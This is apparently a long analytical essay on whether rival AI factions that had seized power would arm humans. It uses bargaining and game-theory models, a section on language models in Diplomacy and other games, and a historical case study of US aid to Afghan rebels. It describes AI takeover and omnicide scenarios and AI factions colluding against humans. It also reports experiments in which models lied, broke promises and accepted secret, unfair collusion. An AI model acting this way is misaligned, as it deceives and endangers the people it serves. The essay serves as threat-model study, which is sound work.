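Civil wars are a discouraging precedent. *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (Walter, 1997) reports that 55% of wars between states from 1940 to 1990 ended through negotiation, compared with 20% of civil wars. The enemies could often agree on terms. Of the 41 civil wars Walter examined, 17 had formal peace talks, and nearly all of those talks produced at least a ceasefire. Walter argues that agreements failed because both sides had to disband their armies and join a single state, after which neither could punish cheating or be confident of surviving an attack.

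Walter found that negotiations always succeeded when an outside power guaranteed the agreement and usually failed when none did. This may overstate the effect of guarantees, because outside powers are probably more willing to offer them where peace already looks likely. Still, Walter's explanation would apply strongly to humans asked to hand back their weapons to an AI faction that could then treat them however it liked.

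In Walter's account, a credible guarantor needs its own interest in keeping the peace, enough force to punish whichever side breaks it, and some visible sign that it will act, such as troops already in place. After a war between two AI factions, there may be no such guarantor. The loser would be gone or powerless, and humans living elsewhere would be too weak. A third faction might have the force, and it might have the interest if it wanted armed humans to keep the winner in check. But it might abandon those humans in exchange for a treaty with the winner.

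Mutual inspection might let AI systems trust each other, but it would be less useful between an AI sponsor and the humans it armed. The humans would have to understand what they were shown, and they could not open their own minds to inspection in return. Fearon suggests that the rising side could give up some of its new strength so that the other has less reason to attack it. For the humans, this would mean returning some of their weapons, which brings back Walter's problem of disarmament. The sponsor might do better to rely on controls, such as weapons it could switch off, than on promises.

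Alternatively, the humans could keep their weapons and live in their own territory, where they could defend their share without a guarantor. States that make peace do much the same, and Walter thinks this is why they find it easier to settle. But the sponsor would have an armed neighbour for as long as the arrangement lasted, and would have to devote resources to watching it every year.

Powell shows that this expense can itself lead to war. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might "drive us to war". In the simplest version of Powell's model, both sides are very patient and neither gains by attacking first. At least one side prefers war if their combined arms spending in each period exceeds what a war would destroy. For example, suppose the faction spent 12% of the two sides' joint resources on arms every year and the humans spent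 6%, for a total of 18%. If a war would permanently reduce those resources by 15%, at least one side would rather fight. A faction much stronger than its humans could spend less on guarding against them, but it would also have had less to fear from arming them.

### When the risk is worth taking

A faction still has to weigh these dangers against how much humans would improve its chances of winning. The following illustrative model does not come from any of the sources.

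Suppose the faction wins with probability p₀ if it fights alone and p₁ if it arms humans. Victory is worth V. After victory, the humans turn on the faction with probability q, which costs it L. Arming them pays if

(p₁ − p₀)V > p₁ × q × L.

The left side is what the faction gains from a better chance of victory. The right side is what it should expect to lose through the humans turning on it, which can happen in this model only if it wins. Let V be 100 and L be 60:

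| Chance of winning alone | Chance with armed humans | Arming pays if q is |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | below about 0.28 |
| 50% | 51% | below about 0.03 |
| 10% | 30% | anything, even 1 |

In the first row, the faction gains 10 by arming humans and loses 36q, so the gain and loss are equal when q is about 0.28. In the last row, it gains 20 and can lose at most 18, so it should arm the humans even if they are certain to turn on it.

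Rearranging the formula makes the pattern clearer. Arming pays if

q < (V/L) × (1 − p₀/p₁).

The decision therefore depends on how much the humans improve the faction's chances relative to its chances without them. A faction with a 10% chance of winning alone can accept a 15% risk of betrayal to gain one percentage point, while a faction with a 50% chance can accept only a 3% risk for the same gain. A faction with a 90% chance should refuse any humans who are more than about 17% likely to turn on it, even if they would make victory certain. Fear of blowback should therefore deter a secure faction but not a desperate one, provided humans can make a real difference to the desperate faction's chances.

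The result for the desperate faction depends partly on L being smaller than V. If the humans' revolt would wipe out everything the faction had won, L would be 100, and the faction in the last row should arm the humans only if q is below about 0.67. The revolt might be worse than losing to the rival, perhaps because the rival would have accepted a surrender. If that raised L to 200, the limit would fall to about 0.33. A faction that could surrender on decent terms therefore has less reason to risk arming humans than it seems to from its chances of winning alone.

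The model leaves out a good deal:

- The humans might turn, desert or change sides before the war is won. They might also do harm without attacking their sponsor, for example by selling its weapons.
- The rival can respond. If it would recruit the humans whenever the faction refused them, the faction's chances without them would be lower than p₀, which makes arming them more attractive. If it would arm humans of its own in reply, p₁ would be lower.
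- The faction can choose how much to give. More weapons would probably raise p₁, but they would also raise q and L.
- The faction would not know q, and the rate at which proxies have turned on human sponsors is only a rough guide to it.

Salehyan offers two conjectures that seem to point the other way. He expects states to use their own forces when their aims are urgent and the stakes are high, and to use rebels when the stakes are lower, because they will not risk losing control over something vital. He also expects strong states to sponsor rebels more readily than weak ones, because they have less to fear from retaliation and can control the rebels better. He leaves both for later research to test.

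The first assumes that the state has its own forces to send. A faction that has lost most of its robots has few left to send, so its alternative to using humans may be defeat. A faction that is badly threatened but still well armed is closer to Salehyan's case and might well prefer to do its own fighting.

The point about control is harder to answer. A losing faction would have fewer machines to watch its humans and less to offer them after the war, so q would probably be highest for the faction with the strongest reason to ignore it. The losing faction might arm humans anyway if it would lose less from their revolt than from defeat by its rival. A secure faction could control them better but would gain less from their help. Any faction whose chances humans could not improve would have no reason to arm them, even if it trusted them completely.

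## The case that humans would not be worth arming

In the illustrative model of victory and betrayal, a desperate faction could accept a high risk of betrayal if arming humans greatly improved its chance of winning. If arming them raised that chance only from 10% to 10.1%, the faction could accept less than a 2% risk, and probably not even that once it counted the resources needed to train them.

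Some authors expect human help to be worth little. Advanced AI systems might be able to do everything humans could do for them, or rival factions might settle their differences and leave humans out.

### What an AI would pay for human help

Aydin Mohseni's *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, from November 2026, models a bargain between humans and an AI. They divide one unit of resources, of which humans get a share x and the AI gets the rest. If the AI does not care about humans, the deals open to them depend on four quantities:

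- **θ** is the AI's independence, meaning the fraction of its full productivity that it keeps without human help. At 0 it can produce nothing alone, and at 1 humans add nothing.
- **x̄** is the share that sustains human labour, institutions and infrastructure. If humans get less, the AI's productivity drops to θ.
- **x_h** is the share that leaves humans as well off as they were before AI.
- **γ** is the loss that humans can impose on the AI if bargaining fails, as a fraction of the most it could produce.

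Suppose for now that γ is zero. An AI that keeps everything produces θ of its maximum. If it gives humans a share x that is at least x̄, it produces 1 − x. So it gains from the deal only if x is less than 1 − θ, while humans do better than before AI only if x is more than x_h. A deal can satisfy both sides only when

θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h).

The AI's raw capability does not appear in this condition because it multiplies the AI's payoff by the same factor with or without a deal.

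Mohseni measures human welfare as 1 − e^(−sx), where s is the productivity of resources in human hands. Before AI, humans had all the resources and s was 1, so x_h is 1/s. Suppose new technology raises s to 20. Humans then need only a twentieth of the resources to live as well as before, so x_h is 0.05. If x̄ is 0.02, exchange can keep humans above their old level of welfare only while θ is below 0.95.

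An AI with θ at 0.90 would give up to 10% of the resources for human help, which is more than enough to sustain human labour. With θ at 0.97 it would give at most 3%. That would keep people working, but their welfare would be about 0.45, compared with 0.63 before AI. With θ at 0.99 it would give nothing, because sustaining human labour would take 2% of the resources and add only 1% to its output. Mohseni's own figures use a less generous s of 3, which makes x_h a third and lowers the θ above which the AI gives nothing to about 0.67.

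Competition between AIs can get humans the full value of their help, but no more. Suppose two AIs want the same humans as partners and only one can have them. If the winner offers the humans x, it gets 1 − x and the loser gets θ, so each AI keeps raising its offer until x reaches 1 − θ, where winning is no better than losing. With θ at 0.97, humans would get no more than 3%, however many AIs were bidding. Mohseni adds that copies of one model may bargain as a single party, in which case they would not bid against each other.

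Humans can also undercut one another. If an AI can get the same help from several identical groups, each group ends up no better off than it would be without a deal. A faction choosing among a hundred similar militias would not need to offer any of them much. The only engineers who could restart a particular power station might be able to bargain for more.

Humans may not get a good deal even when one is possible. Mohseni traces an illustrative path on which the AI's capability, independence and bargaining power rise together. On this path, humans fall below their old level when θ is only about 0.34, roughly half the limit, because the AI can by then insist on better terms for itself.

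All this concerns whether humans would live as well as they did before AI, which is a higher standard than whether a faction would find them useful. Disempowered people might accept far less than x_h. In the example with x̄ at 0.02, the AI gains from maintaining human labour until θ reaches 0.98. Humans are therefore worth employing, over some range, on terms that leave them worse off than before.

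War could also change θ. Mohseni's model has no war between AIs, but a faction that was almost independent in peacetime might need people again if its rival destroyed its robots. If θ fell from 0.99 to 0.90, the faction would go from offering humans nothing to offering them as much as a tenth of its resources. It would have less reason to keep giving humans resources once it had rebuilt its factories. Mohseni points out that most horses and mules in the United States disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

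### How weapons would change the price

When humans can do damage, an AI that refuses a deal can expect to keep only θ − γ of its maximum output, so it will accept any human share up to roughly

1 − θ + γ.

Suppose θ is 0.97 and humans could destroy 3% of the AI's potential output. The AI would now give them up to 6%, more than the 5% they need to live as well as before. Even an AI that needed nothing from humans would leave them that well off if γ were greater than x_h and it had no better way to avoid the damage.

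Mohseni does not consider weapons that one AI gives humans for use against another. But we can infer that such weapons would usually raise γ against the sponsor too, since most would work against either faction. In the example, the sponsor might have to give up another 3% of its resources even if no one attacked it. A sponsor that cared about humans might not mind much, but an indifferent one would hesitate unless the harm to its rival was worth more than the extra resources it gave up.

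Those payments might not last, because γ is a fraction of what the sponsor can produce and shrinks if the sponsor grows while the weapons stay the same. If the sponsor's output grew tenfold after the war, γ would fall from 0.03 to 0.003, and the most the sponsor would give humans would fall from 6% to 3.3%. A sponsor that expected to grow quickly might worry less about arming people, and those people would have less reason to think their weapons would protect them for long.

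Mohseni assumes, and does not try to prove, several things on which the wider argument depends:

- More capable AIs become more independent of humans. This might not happen if new tasks for humans kept appearing.
- Their bargaining power also grows.
- Conflict becomes cheaper for them, relative to what they can produce, and more costly for humans.
- Each side usually bargains as one party. This fits a war between factions badly, although part of the paper does allow for several AIs or several groups of humans.
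- AI variants that keep more resources for themselves spread faster than generous ones. This matters for Mohseni's claim that AIs which care about humans will tend to die out unless something punishes the others.

Mohseni also argues that once humans had no leverage, an AI with limitless goals would give them enough only if it cared about almost nothing else. An AI with modest goals might leave them alone because it would lose little by doing so, but it would still have no reason to arm them.

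### Would the factions settle with each other?

Even useful humans might stay unarmed if the factions preferred to deal with one another. Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI risk, argues that AI systems with conflicting goals would probably ally against humans. They might reason so similarly that each could predict the others' actions. They might also inspect each other's code and build a joint successor that pursued a weighted mix of their goals. Ruthenis finds both plausible but thinks the argument holds without them, because powerful parties can talk to each other faster and more often than weak parties can talk to them. This gives the powerful parties more chances to adjust a deal in their own favour.

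Ruthenis illustrates this with a tribe whose land two industrial nations want to colonise. The nations hate each other far more than they dislike the tribe, so one member of the tribe tries to decide which nation wins. The tribe knows where the resources are, and it offers to lead one nation's rivals into a trap in return for protection and a share of the proceeds.

The tribe's offer is sensible, and the nation that receives it considers it honestly. But the two nations deal with each other much more often than either deals with the tribe. Their diplomats hint at the tribe's offer to gain an advantage, and each hint lowers its value by making the other side more suspicious. Eventually the other side makes a better offer than the tribe could, and the two nations cheat the tribe together.

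One critic objected that the colonising nations fought each other, cooperated very little, and had tribes on both sides of their wars. Ruthenis accepted this but asked how often the colonised people ended up better off, especially when they tried to play both sides. The critic answered that outcomes varied greatly, that the Cherokee fared much better than the Susquehannock or the Pequot, and that their choice of allies seemed to have mattered.

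Ruthenis's answer is a good warning to humans, but it does not show that factions would leave them unarmed. A coloniser can arm a tribe, use it and abandon it without making peace with a rival coloniser. To keep humans unarmed, the factions would have to put their shared interest ahead of the war, and the critic's examples suggest that colonisers often failed to do that.

Davidson and Finnveden's debate about collusion, in the comments on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, is partly about the same claim. Davidson thought AIs would communicate with each other no better than with humans, which would remove the advantage Ruthenis relies on. His view seems doubtful for factions after a takeover, when they would no longer have to hide their messages from human overseers and could exchange long proposals in seconds.

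Davidson also compared AIs that seize power to revolutionaries, who often turn on each other after undermining the rule of law. Finnveden thought that as AIs became smarter, they would stop making mistakes such as failing to strike deals with each other. But he was describing AIs that planned a takeover together, not factions already at war.

In *The Many Kings Problem*, a working paper from May 2026, Song goes much further than Davidson, arguing that AI systems capable of getting rid of humans will be unable to agree to do it. Song argues that they will disagree about who founded their order, who may suspend its rules and who has the final say, and that greater intelligence will only give them better arguments for their rival positions.

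Song supports this with a result about group judgement. Suppose three factions must decide whether humans have broken the peace, whether breaking it forfeits protection, and so whether to destroy them. The first answers yes to both questions. The second accepts only that humans broke the peace, and the third only that breaking it would forfeit protection. Each question therefore gets a majority of yes votes, but only the first faction supports destroying humans. No voting rule that meets a few reasonable conditions, such as treating all voters alike, can avoid every such contradiction.

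But factions can make a deal without agreeing on its justification, and they can drop one of the conditions, for instance by letting the strongest decide. A single faction can also attack humans without anyone's consent. Song concedes that AI systems could become more alike if they merged or if one trained to imitate another, and that this is easier because only a few companies build the most advanced systems.

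Even if Song is right, disagreement among the factions would mainly keep humans alive. They would survive partly because accepting a human ruling would be an easy way for the factions to end disputes. Serving as judges would give no faction a reason to arm them. They would be useful in slow arguments about authority, but much less so in an emergency that the factions had to settle at machine speed.

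### Could a pact keep humans unarmed?

Suppose two factions must each decide whether to arm humans. The numbers below are invented, and the first in each pair is what faction A gets.

| | B refrains | B arms humans |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A arms humans** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by arming humans whether or not B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B refrains, and 2 instead of 1 if B arms them. The same is true for B, so both arm humans and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had refrained. Their human forces more or less cancel out, and each faction is left with an armed population to manage.

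This is a prisoner's dilemma, but whether it remains one depends on how much arming humans harms the sponsor. If fear of blowback lowered the payoff of any faction that armed humans by more than one further point, each would do better not to arm them, whatever the other did, and the factions would need no pact. They would also need no pact if human soldiers added nothing to either side's chances. A pact matters only when each faction would gain from arming humans but both would be worse off if both did so.

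Repetition could hold such a pact together. Suppose the factions face the same choice every month, and once one of them arms humans, both do so from then on. A faction that refrains gets 3 each month, and one that breaks the pact gets 4 once and 2 in every later month. If it gives next month a weight of δ compared with this one, refraining pays when

3 / (1 − δ) ≥ 4 + 2δ / (1 − δ),

which means that δ must be at least one half. A faction close to defeat might well fall short of that. And if human soldiers could win the war at once, the other side would have no chance to retaliate.

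A pact would also have to solve several practical problems:

- The factions would have to agree on what counts as arming. Missiles obviously would, but a hospital, a school of engineering or a self-governing town might not.
- They would need a way to detect cheating. A convoy of drones is hard to hide, but a faction could send humans a description of its rival's weaknesses in a single message.
- They would need a penalty that took effect before the newly armed humans could change the course of the war.
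- Every faction able to supply humans would have to join, because one outsider could arm them all.
- Each member would have to prefer the pact to what it expected without one. A losing faction might not, because mutual restraint would leave it on course for defeat.

Rival AI factions might agree not to arm humans, much as European powers agreed in 1890 to restrict arms sales in Africa. The factions might do better than states have if they could inspect each other's software, but they would face a commitment problem if holding back now would leave one of them too weak to enforce the pact later. Two secure, evenly matched factions would probably find the pact easiest to keep, but they would also have the least need for human soldiers.

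### How language models behave in alliances

Researchers have watched language models make and break alliances in games, though they cannot yet observe AI factions at war. A popular choice is Diplomacy, a board game in which seven European powers compete for 34 supply centres and the first to hold 18 wins. Players negotiate before each move, but their promises are not binding. Every's *Would Your LLM Ever Lie to You* describes a game in which OpenAI's model o3 led a coalition to stop Germany while secretly protecting Germany from elimination, then took the victory for itself at the last moment.

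*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models kept their promises in the board game Diplomacy. Each tested model played France against six copies of a small model called Devstral-Small. For four of the tested models, another language model identified France's promises in eight games each and checked whether France's next orders honoured them. On average, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35% of its promises and Kimi K2 broke 51%, with the other two in between.

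The models broke 60% to 78% of their promises to join an attack or support another player's units, but only 10% to 30% of their promises to stay neutral. A pact against arming humans would also be a promise to refrain from doing something, so it might be the kind they kept most often. The figures are rough, since the judging model's verdicts stayed the same for only 84% of a sample of 50 messages when the researchers varied its settings.

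Another experiment by Duffy and colleagues put a model in a position more like that of humans. Every other power considered Turkey an enemy, and the model playing Turkey had one round of talks to change some minds. The researchers told it which method of persuasion to use and ran 20 trials of each method. Appeals to reason, empathy or fairness achieved very little. Lies worked in 11% of attempts, and sincere apologies also did better than argument. A command from a fake administrator worked in 31%.

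This suggests that a weak party would struggle to split a hostile coalition by pointing out its members' interests. But Turkey was talking to copies of a single small model, Mistral-Small, which may be unusually easy to fool and hard to reason with. Humans would also be trying to deceive systems much cleverer than themselves.

Diplomacy has a more basic limitation. It is a zero-sum game in which players still need coalitions, as *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) points out. An alliance that lasts too long may hand the game to one of its members, whereas two AI factions could divide the world and stop fighting. Some models were also bad at alliances. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) found that OpenAI's o1 played considerably worse when it could negotiate, and that models often stuck to simple patterns of talk instead of adapting to betrayals or new alliances.

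Games in which both sides can gain are closer to the choice in the table. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) found that models tended to cooperate over several rounds instead of settling on strategies that were each the best reply to the other. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) had models play repeated games, including one in which each represented a nation, and found that short, non-binding messages made their play more stable. If factions behaved like this, they might keep a pact to leave humans unarmed even without a way to enforce it.

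AI models might behave worse if they had to choose only once. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in six one-shot games with groups of three to five players. The models broke public promises in 56.6% of the scenarios. In games with just two options, they took more than 70% of the chances to gain by breaking one. However, the researchers assigned the promises, and a model might be more likely to break a promise it didn't choose to make.

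Models seem willing to form secret alliances. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered twelve models a private channel or private advice to share with one partner in a four-player game, and described the offer as secret and unfair to the other players. Ten of the models accepted at least 98% of the time. The two that refused, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, often accepted the same offer when the researchers did not call it unfair.

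A willing model did not always form an alliance, because its chosen partner also had to agree. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of a private channel, but only 30% of those offers led to a working alliance, compared with 3% for private advice. It usually picked Claude, which refused every invitation. A bloc of colluding AI factions might similarly fail if one important faction stayed out, and that faction could then arm humans without breaking any promise.

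All the players in that experiment were AIs, so it could not show whether they would rather have sided with humans. Two other studies looked at how models treat each group:

- Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, had twelve models answer questions after seeing seven other participants agree on a wrong answer. The models adopted that answer 13.3% of the time when the participants had no labels, 17.4% when the label was "AI assistant" and 11.8% when it was "human participant". The last figure was not significantly different from the first. Asking the models to reason before answering removed most of the effects of group identity.
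- Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, had 64 agents divide points between members of two groups. The agents favoured their own group when the other one also consisted of AIs, but not when the researchers told them it was human. The bias returned when they doubted that the other group really was human.

In the point-sharing experiment, the models treated a rival group of AIs worse than they treated humans, which mildly supports the hope that AI factions would sooner side with people than with each other. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to a norm about humans that the models had learned. But AI systems that had seized power from humans would presumably have lost most of that norm or learned to ignore it.

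None of these experiments let an AI player arm a weaker party and then face the consequences. The models played for points, and most were well behind the best models of late 2026. The results show that language models can collude, cheat and cooperate, depending strongly on the rules of the game, but not which of these behaviors would prevail between factions fighting for survival.

### What might happen to the winners

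Humans could be worth arming for one war and of no use afterwards. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, by Andrew Critch and Jacob Tsimerman, includes a story about two ruling AI systems. The humans who accept the new government win their war and seem at first to have chosen well. The AI systems make their lives pleasant and entertaining, and many fall in love with AIs whose job is to keep them content.

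Meanwhile, the two systems privately build a large robot fleet and an economy that does not need people. The survivors do not notice, because they no longer have the power to investigate matters of national or international security. Once the new economy is running, the systems destroy the survivors.

In Mohseni's terms, θ rises to 1 while nobody on the human side measures it. Critch and Tsimerman do not say what happened to the victors' weapons, but weapons would have protected the victors only if they had known when to use them. Before agreeing to fight for an AI faction, people would therefore need to ensure that after the war they could inspect its factories and would still have enough weapons to make it let them in.

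## Afghanistan: what the sponsors gave and what came back

People who warn against arming a dangerous ally usually bring up Afghanistan, where the United States armed Islamic rebels against the Soviet Union in the 1980s. Some commanders who had taken American money later fought American troops, and the war helped to create the movement that Osama bin Laden led. The common claim that bin Laden was himself one of the rebels the United States armed, and so turned on his sponsor on 11 September 2001, is mostly wrong.

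The case resembles an AI faction's choice in one important way. A superpower that did not want to fight its rival directly paid a much weaker people to fight it, and many of those people had goals for after the war that the superpower did not share.

### Who paid, who delivered and who chose

Communists seized power in Afghanistan in 1978 and soon faced revolts. On 3 July 1979 President Carter approved propaganda against the new government and up to $695,000 in cash and non-lethal supplies for the rebels. American officials had also considered sending weapons through another country, but they feared this would provoke the Soviet Union. Soviet troops invaded anyway that December, and two days later the United States began to supply weapons.

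Spiers's *Briefing Memorandum From the Director of the Bureau of Intelligence and Research* described the early supply line to the secretary of state in 1980. The CIA supplied Soviet-made rifles, machine guns, mines and anti-tank rockets, first from its own reserves and then from the international arms market. American planes flew the weapons to Saudi Arabia, Saudi planes took them to Pakistan, and Pakistani instructors trained the rebels. No American in Pakistan took part in the transport or training.

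Saudi Arabia agreed to match the American money. In *Anatomy of a Victory* (1992), Steve Coll, who covered the region for the Washington Post, reported that the United States spent more than $2 billion during the 1980s, which made this the largest covert programme since the Second World War. If the Saudis matched all of it, the two governments spent over $4 billion.

Pakistan's military intelligence service, the ISI, decided which rebels got the weapons. In *Ghost Wars* (2004), Coll suggests that Vietnam had made the CIA reluctant to get involved in other countries' politics, so it concentrated on the Soviet Union and let the Pakistanis choose which Afghan factions to favour. Their favourite was Gulbuddin Hekmatyar, an Islamist who refused to shake President Reagan's hand.

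Pakistan's military ruler, Zia-ul-Haq, had his own reasons to take part. Chalmers Johnson, in a London Review of Books review of *Ghost Wars*, writes that Zia feared being squeezed between a Soviet-dominated Afghanistan and a hostile India, and that the Pashtuns, who live on both sides of the Afghan border, might try to form their own state. He supported Islamists partly out of conviction and partly to counter these threats.

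Frank Anderson, who headed the CIA's Afghan task force, said in an interview published by the National Security Archive that all but a tiny faction of the fighters belonged to groups Americans would call fundamentalist. He said his colleagues had not expected post-war Afghanistan to be very friendly to the United States and had discussed the problem throughout the war, but they kept helping the fighters. This counts against the idea that a sponsor that looks ahead will hold back, although the officers seem to have expected an unfriendly government rather than attacks on American cities.

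Relying on Pakistan caused other problems. In October 1984 William Casey, the CIA's director, proposed smuggling propaganda into the Soviet Union's Muslim republics. Pakistani officers went further, training Afghans for raids on Soviet territory and giving them CIA supplies. According to Coll, this alarmed officials in Washington, who feared a large Soviet response and refused to hand over satellite photographs of targets inside the Soviet Union. An AI faction might face the same danger if it armed humans to avoid attacking its rival openly, because the humans could choose targets that provoked the war it was trying to avoid.

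Pakistan could also ask for something in return. After the invasion Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, told him that the United States could no longer let concern about nuclear weapons dictate its policy towards Pakistan. Pakistan went on to build a bomb. The rebels had nothing to do with this, so a count of proxies that turned on their sponsors would not include it, but it may have been one of the programme's more serious harms.

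### The Stinger missiles

At first the United States wanted the rebels only to harass the Soviet army. By 1984 Soviet special forces were attacking rebel supply lines from helicopters, and some American congressmen thought the rebels might lose. Vincent Cannistraro, a CIA officer on the White House staff, complained that American aid was "just enough to get a very brave people killed". Salehyan describes much the same rationing from the sponsor's side.

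In March 1985 Reagan signed a directive that set a new goal of defeating the Soviet troops and encouraging them to leave. Mohammed Yousaf, the Pakistani general who supervised the supplies, told Coll that arms deliveries rose from 10,000 tons in 1983 to 65,000 tons a year by 1987. The CIA also sent satellite photographs, intercepts of Soviet messages, bomb timers and specialists to help plan attacks.

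Deciding whether to supply anti-aircraft missiles was harder. In 1980 Spiers had called the lack of them the rebels' most critical gap. Egypt had just given 15 Soviet-made launchers, but Zia hesitated to pass them on because he thought they might trigger a sharp Soviet reaction. The Stinger, a shoulder-fired American missile that homes in on an aircraft's heat, raised further worries. Any wreckage would show who had supplied it, and CIA officers already doubted that they could keep a bigger programme secret. Critics also warned that the missiles might reach people who would use them against the United States. Senator Dennis DeConcini said in 1986 that an anti-American guerrilla with a Stinger could turn an American aircraft "into a bright orange inferno".

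The United States sent Stingers only after Swiss guns and British missiles had failed. Pakistani officers trained on them in America in June 1986, then opened a school for the rebels with an electronic simulator to avoid using up real missiles. The rebels began firing Stingers that September. According to a widely quoted American army estimate, they hit about 269 aircraft with some 340 shots, a rate of 79%, which sceptics consider far too high. The threat of Stingers also led Soviet pilots to fly higher, out of the missiles' reach, where they bombed less accurately.

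It is unclear whether the missiles drove the Soviet army out. The Diplomat's *Afghanistan and The Stinger Myth* (2015) notes that many former American hawks have no doubt that they did. Alan Kuperman published the best-known case against this view in 1999, and the order of events supports him. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, called the war a bleeding wound in February 1986, seven months before the rebels fired their first Stinger. By that November he was telling colleagues to end it within about two years. Defenders of the missile can reply that Gorbachev could still have abandoned this plan. The last Soviet troops did not leave until February 1989, and heavy losses in the meantime would have made it harder for him to change his mind.

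The Stinger probably mattered less than its admirers think, but the larger effort may have mattered a good deal. Coll found that even sharp critics of the CIA agreed that the 1985 escalation had made a major military difference. An AI faction would have to estimate in advance how much a weapon would improve its chances, and four decades later historians still disagree about how much the Stinger helped.

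The CIA struggled to get the missiles back. It had handed out more than 2,000, and Coll reports that about 600 were missing by the mid-1990s. The agency could not disable them remotely, so it offered to buy them back, on a budget of tens of millions of dollars a year. At the going rate of about $100,000 each, all 600 would have cost around $60 million, roughly 3% of what the United States had spent on the rebels.

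The Taliban, an Islamist movement that emerged in 1994, refused to sell their Stingers. After they captured Kabul, the Afghan capital, the CIA officer Gary Schroen flew to their base in Kandahar and offered to buy the 53 missiles he understood they had. Taliban officials told him that they expected a war with Iran, would need the missiles against its air force, and were keeping the batteries fresh.

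Slate reports that the rebels gave other missiles to allies in Tajikistan, Chechnya and Algeria, and that Kuperman counted Somalia, Iraq and North Korea among the countries that acquired Stingers. In October 2001, as American helicopters prepared to enter Afghanistan, the Taliban had about 100 Stingers, according to intelligence estimates reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Troops Could Face Missiles U.S. Sent Afghanistan in ‘80s*. DeConcini's warning then looked prescient, but the feared losses do not seem to have happened.

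### Did the CIA arm bin Laden?

Johnson makes the charge most boldly in his review, where he describes al-Qaeda as an organisation that American leaders "helped create and arm". He also writes that the CIA had built bin Laden the camp where he announced in February 1998 that Muslims had a duty to kill Americans.

The direct evidence suggests otherwise. In *The Foundation of the New Terrorism*, a chapter of its report, the 9/11 Commission found that bin Laden and his comrades had their own support and training and "received little or no assistance from the United States". Coll, who interviewed about 200 people, found no evidence that the CIA had been in direct contact with bin Laden. According to the commission's notes, CIA officers remembered having little to do with the Arab volunteers, whom they thought militarily insignificant. The notes also cite a memoir by Ayman al-Zawahiri, later bin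 Laden's deputy, who denied that the volunteers had taken even "one penny" from America.

The CIA and al-Qaeda both had reasons to deny a connection, so their matching denials are weaker evidence than they seem. A better reason to believe them is that bin Laden did not need American money. He could draw on part of his family's fortune, and rich donors in Saudi Arabia and the Gulf paid for much of what the volunteers used.

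Bin Laden may have had some indirect American help. American weapons passed through the ISI, and Coll thinks bin Laden worked closely with its Afghan bureau. His ties to Saudi Arabia seem to have been closer, and he was apparently a working partner of its intelligence service in the mid-1980s. A senior Saudi intelligence officer had taught him at school, and bin Laden brought bulldozers to the frontier to build roads, depots and clinics for rebels the Saudis favoured.

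Bin Laden's quarrel with the Saudi monarchy began after the Soviet troops had left. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, he offered to raise an army of veterans to drive the Iraqis out. The Saudis turned him down and invited American troops into the kingdom instead. He denounced the decision, had his passport taken away, and managed to leave the country in 1991. This fits the argument that victory removes the enemy that held a sponsor and its proxy together. But the embassy bombings of 1998 probably do not count as a case of an American proxy turning on its sponsor, though they are the most promising example of one in Johnson's book.

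### What the war left behind

There is much stronger evidence that the war gave foreign fighters training and contacts. The 9/11 Commission says bin Laden and the Palestinian cleric Abdullah Azzam set up a bureau that channelled volunteers into Afghanistan. Mosques and boarding houses in many countries, including a mosque in Brooklyn, recruited for the war. Some of the Americans recruited this way later took part in attacks in the United States and East Africa. When the Soviet Union announced its withdrawal in 1988, bin Laden and Azzam decided to keep their organisation for future wars and named it al-Qaeda, "the base".

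The war also gave them confidence. Bin Laden later cited the Soviet retreat as proof that a ragged army of devout Muslims could beat a superpower, and said they would beat the Americans too. A sponsor that helps its proxy defeat a stronger enemy may teach onlookers that strong enemies can lose. An AI faction might worry about this even if the humans it armed stayed loyal, because other humans might learn the same lesson.

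It is hard to say how much of this the Americans caused. They did not pay for the volunteers' network, but their weapons kept the war going and helped the rebels win it. Johnson suggests that bin Laden ended up with a private army of 35,000. The commission cites American estimates that only 10,000 to 20,000 fighters passed through camps he supported between 1996 and September 2001, and thinks that no more than a few hundred joined al-Qaeda.

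Some commanders who had received CIA support did fight the United States. Hekmatyar called for war on American forces after they entered Afghanistan in 2001, and made peace with the Afghan government only in 2016. Jalaluddin Haqqani joined the Taliban, and his network became one of the most dangerous that American troops faced. American officials blamed it for a 2011 attack on the US embassy in Kabul. These are the clearest cases of proxies turning on the United States, but both men were fighting an army that had come to their country, more than a decade after the war the United States had paid them to fight.

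Other veterans stayed useful to the CIA. In the 1990s it hired Afghans who had worked for it against the Soviet Union, first to look for a gunman who had killed two people outside its headquarters and then to follow bin Laden. It also worked with Ahmed Shah Massoud, a leading rebel commander who was fighting the Taliban.

Even a proxy that shared its sponsor's enemy was hard to control. Around the start of 2000 the CIA told Massoud that bin Laden was visiting a camp near Jalalabad, and Massoud sent men with rockets to shell it. The agency's lawyers objected that it had no authority to help kill bin Laden. When CIA officers asked Massoud to call the men back, he said they were on mules and had no radios. The men shelled the camp and, as far as anyone knew, hit nobody.

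The collapse of Afghanistan after 1992 probably did more to help al-Qaeda than any weapon the CIA supplied. After the Soviet army left, the State Department wanted to help the United Nations arrange a political settlement, but the CIA thought the United States no longer had interests there that justified the risk. The government of Najibullah, the Soviet-backed president, lasted until 1992, when the CIA also ended its aid. Hekmatyar tried to take full power, Massoud stopped him, and the former rebels fought each other with weapons the superpowers had left behind.

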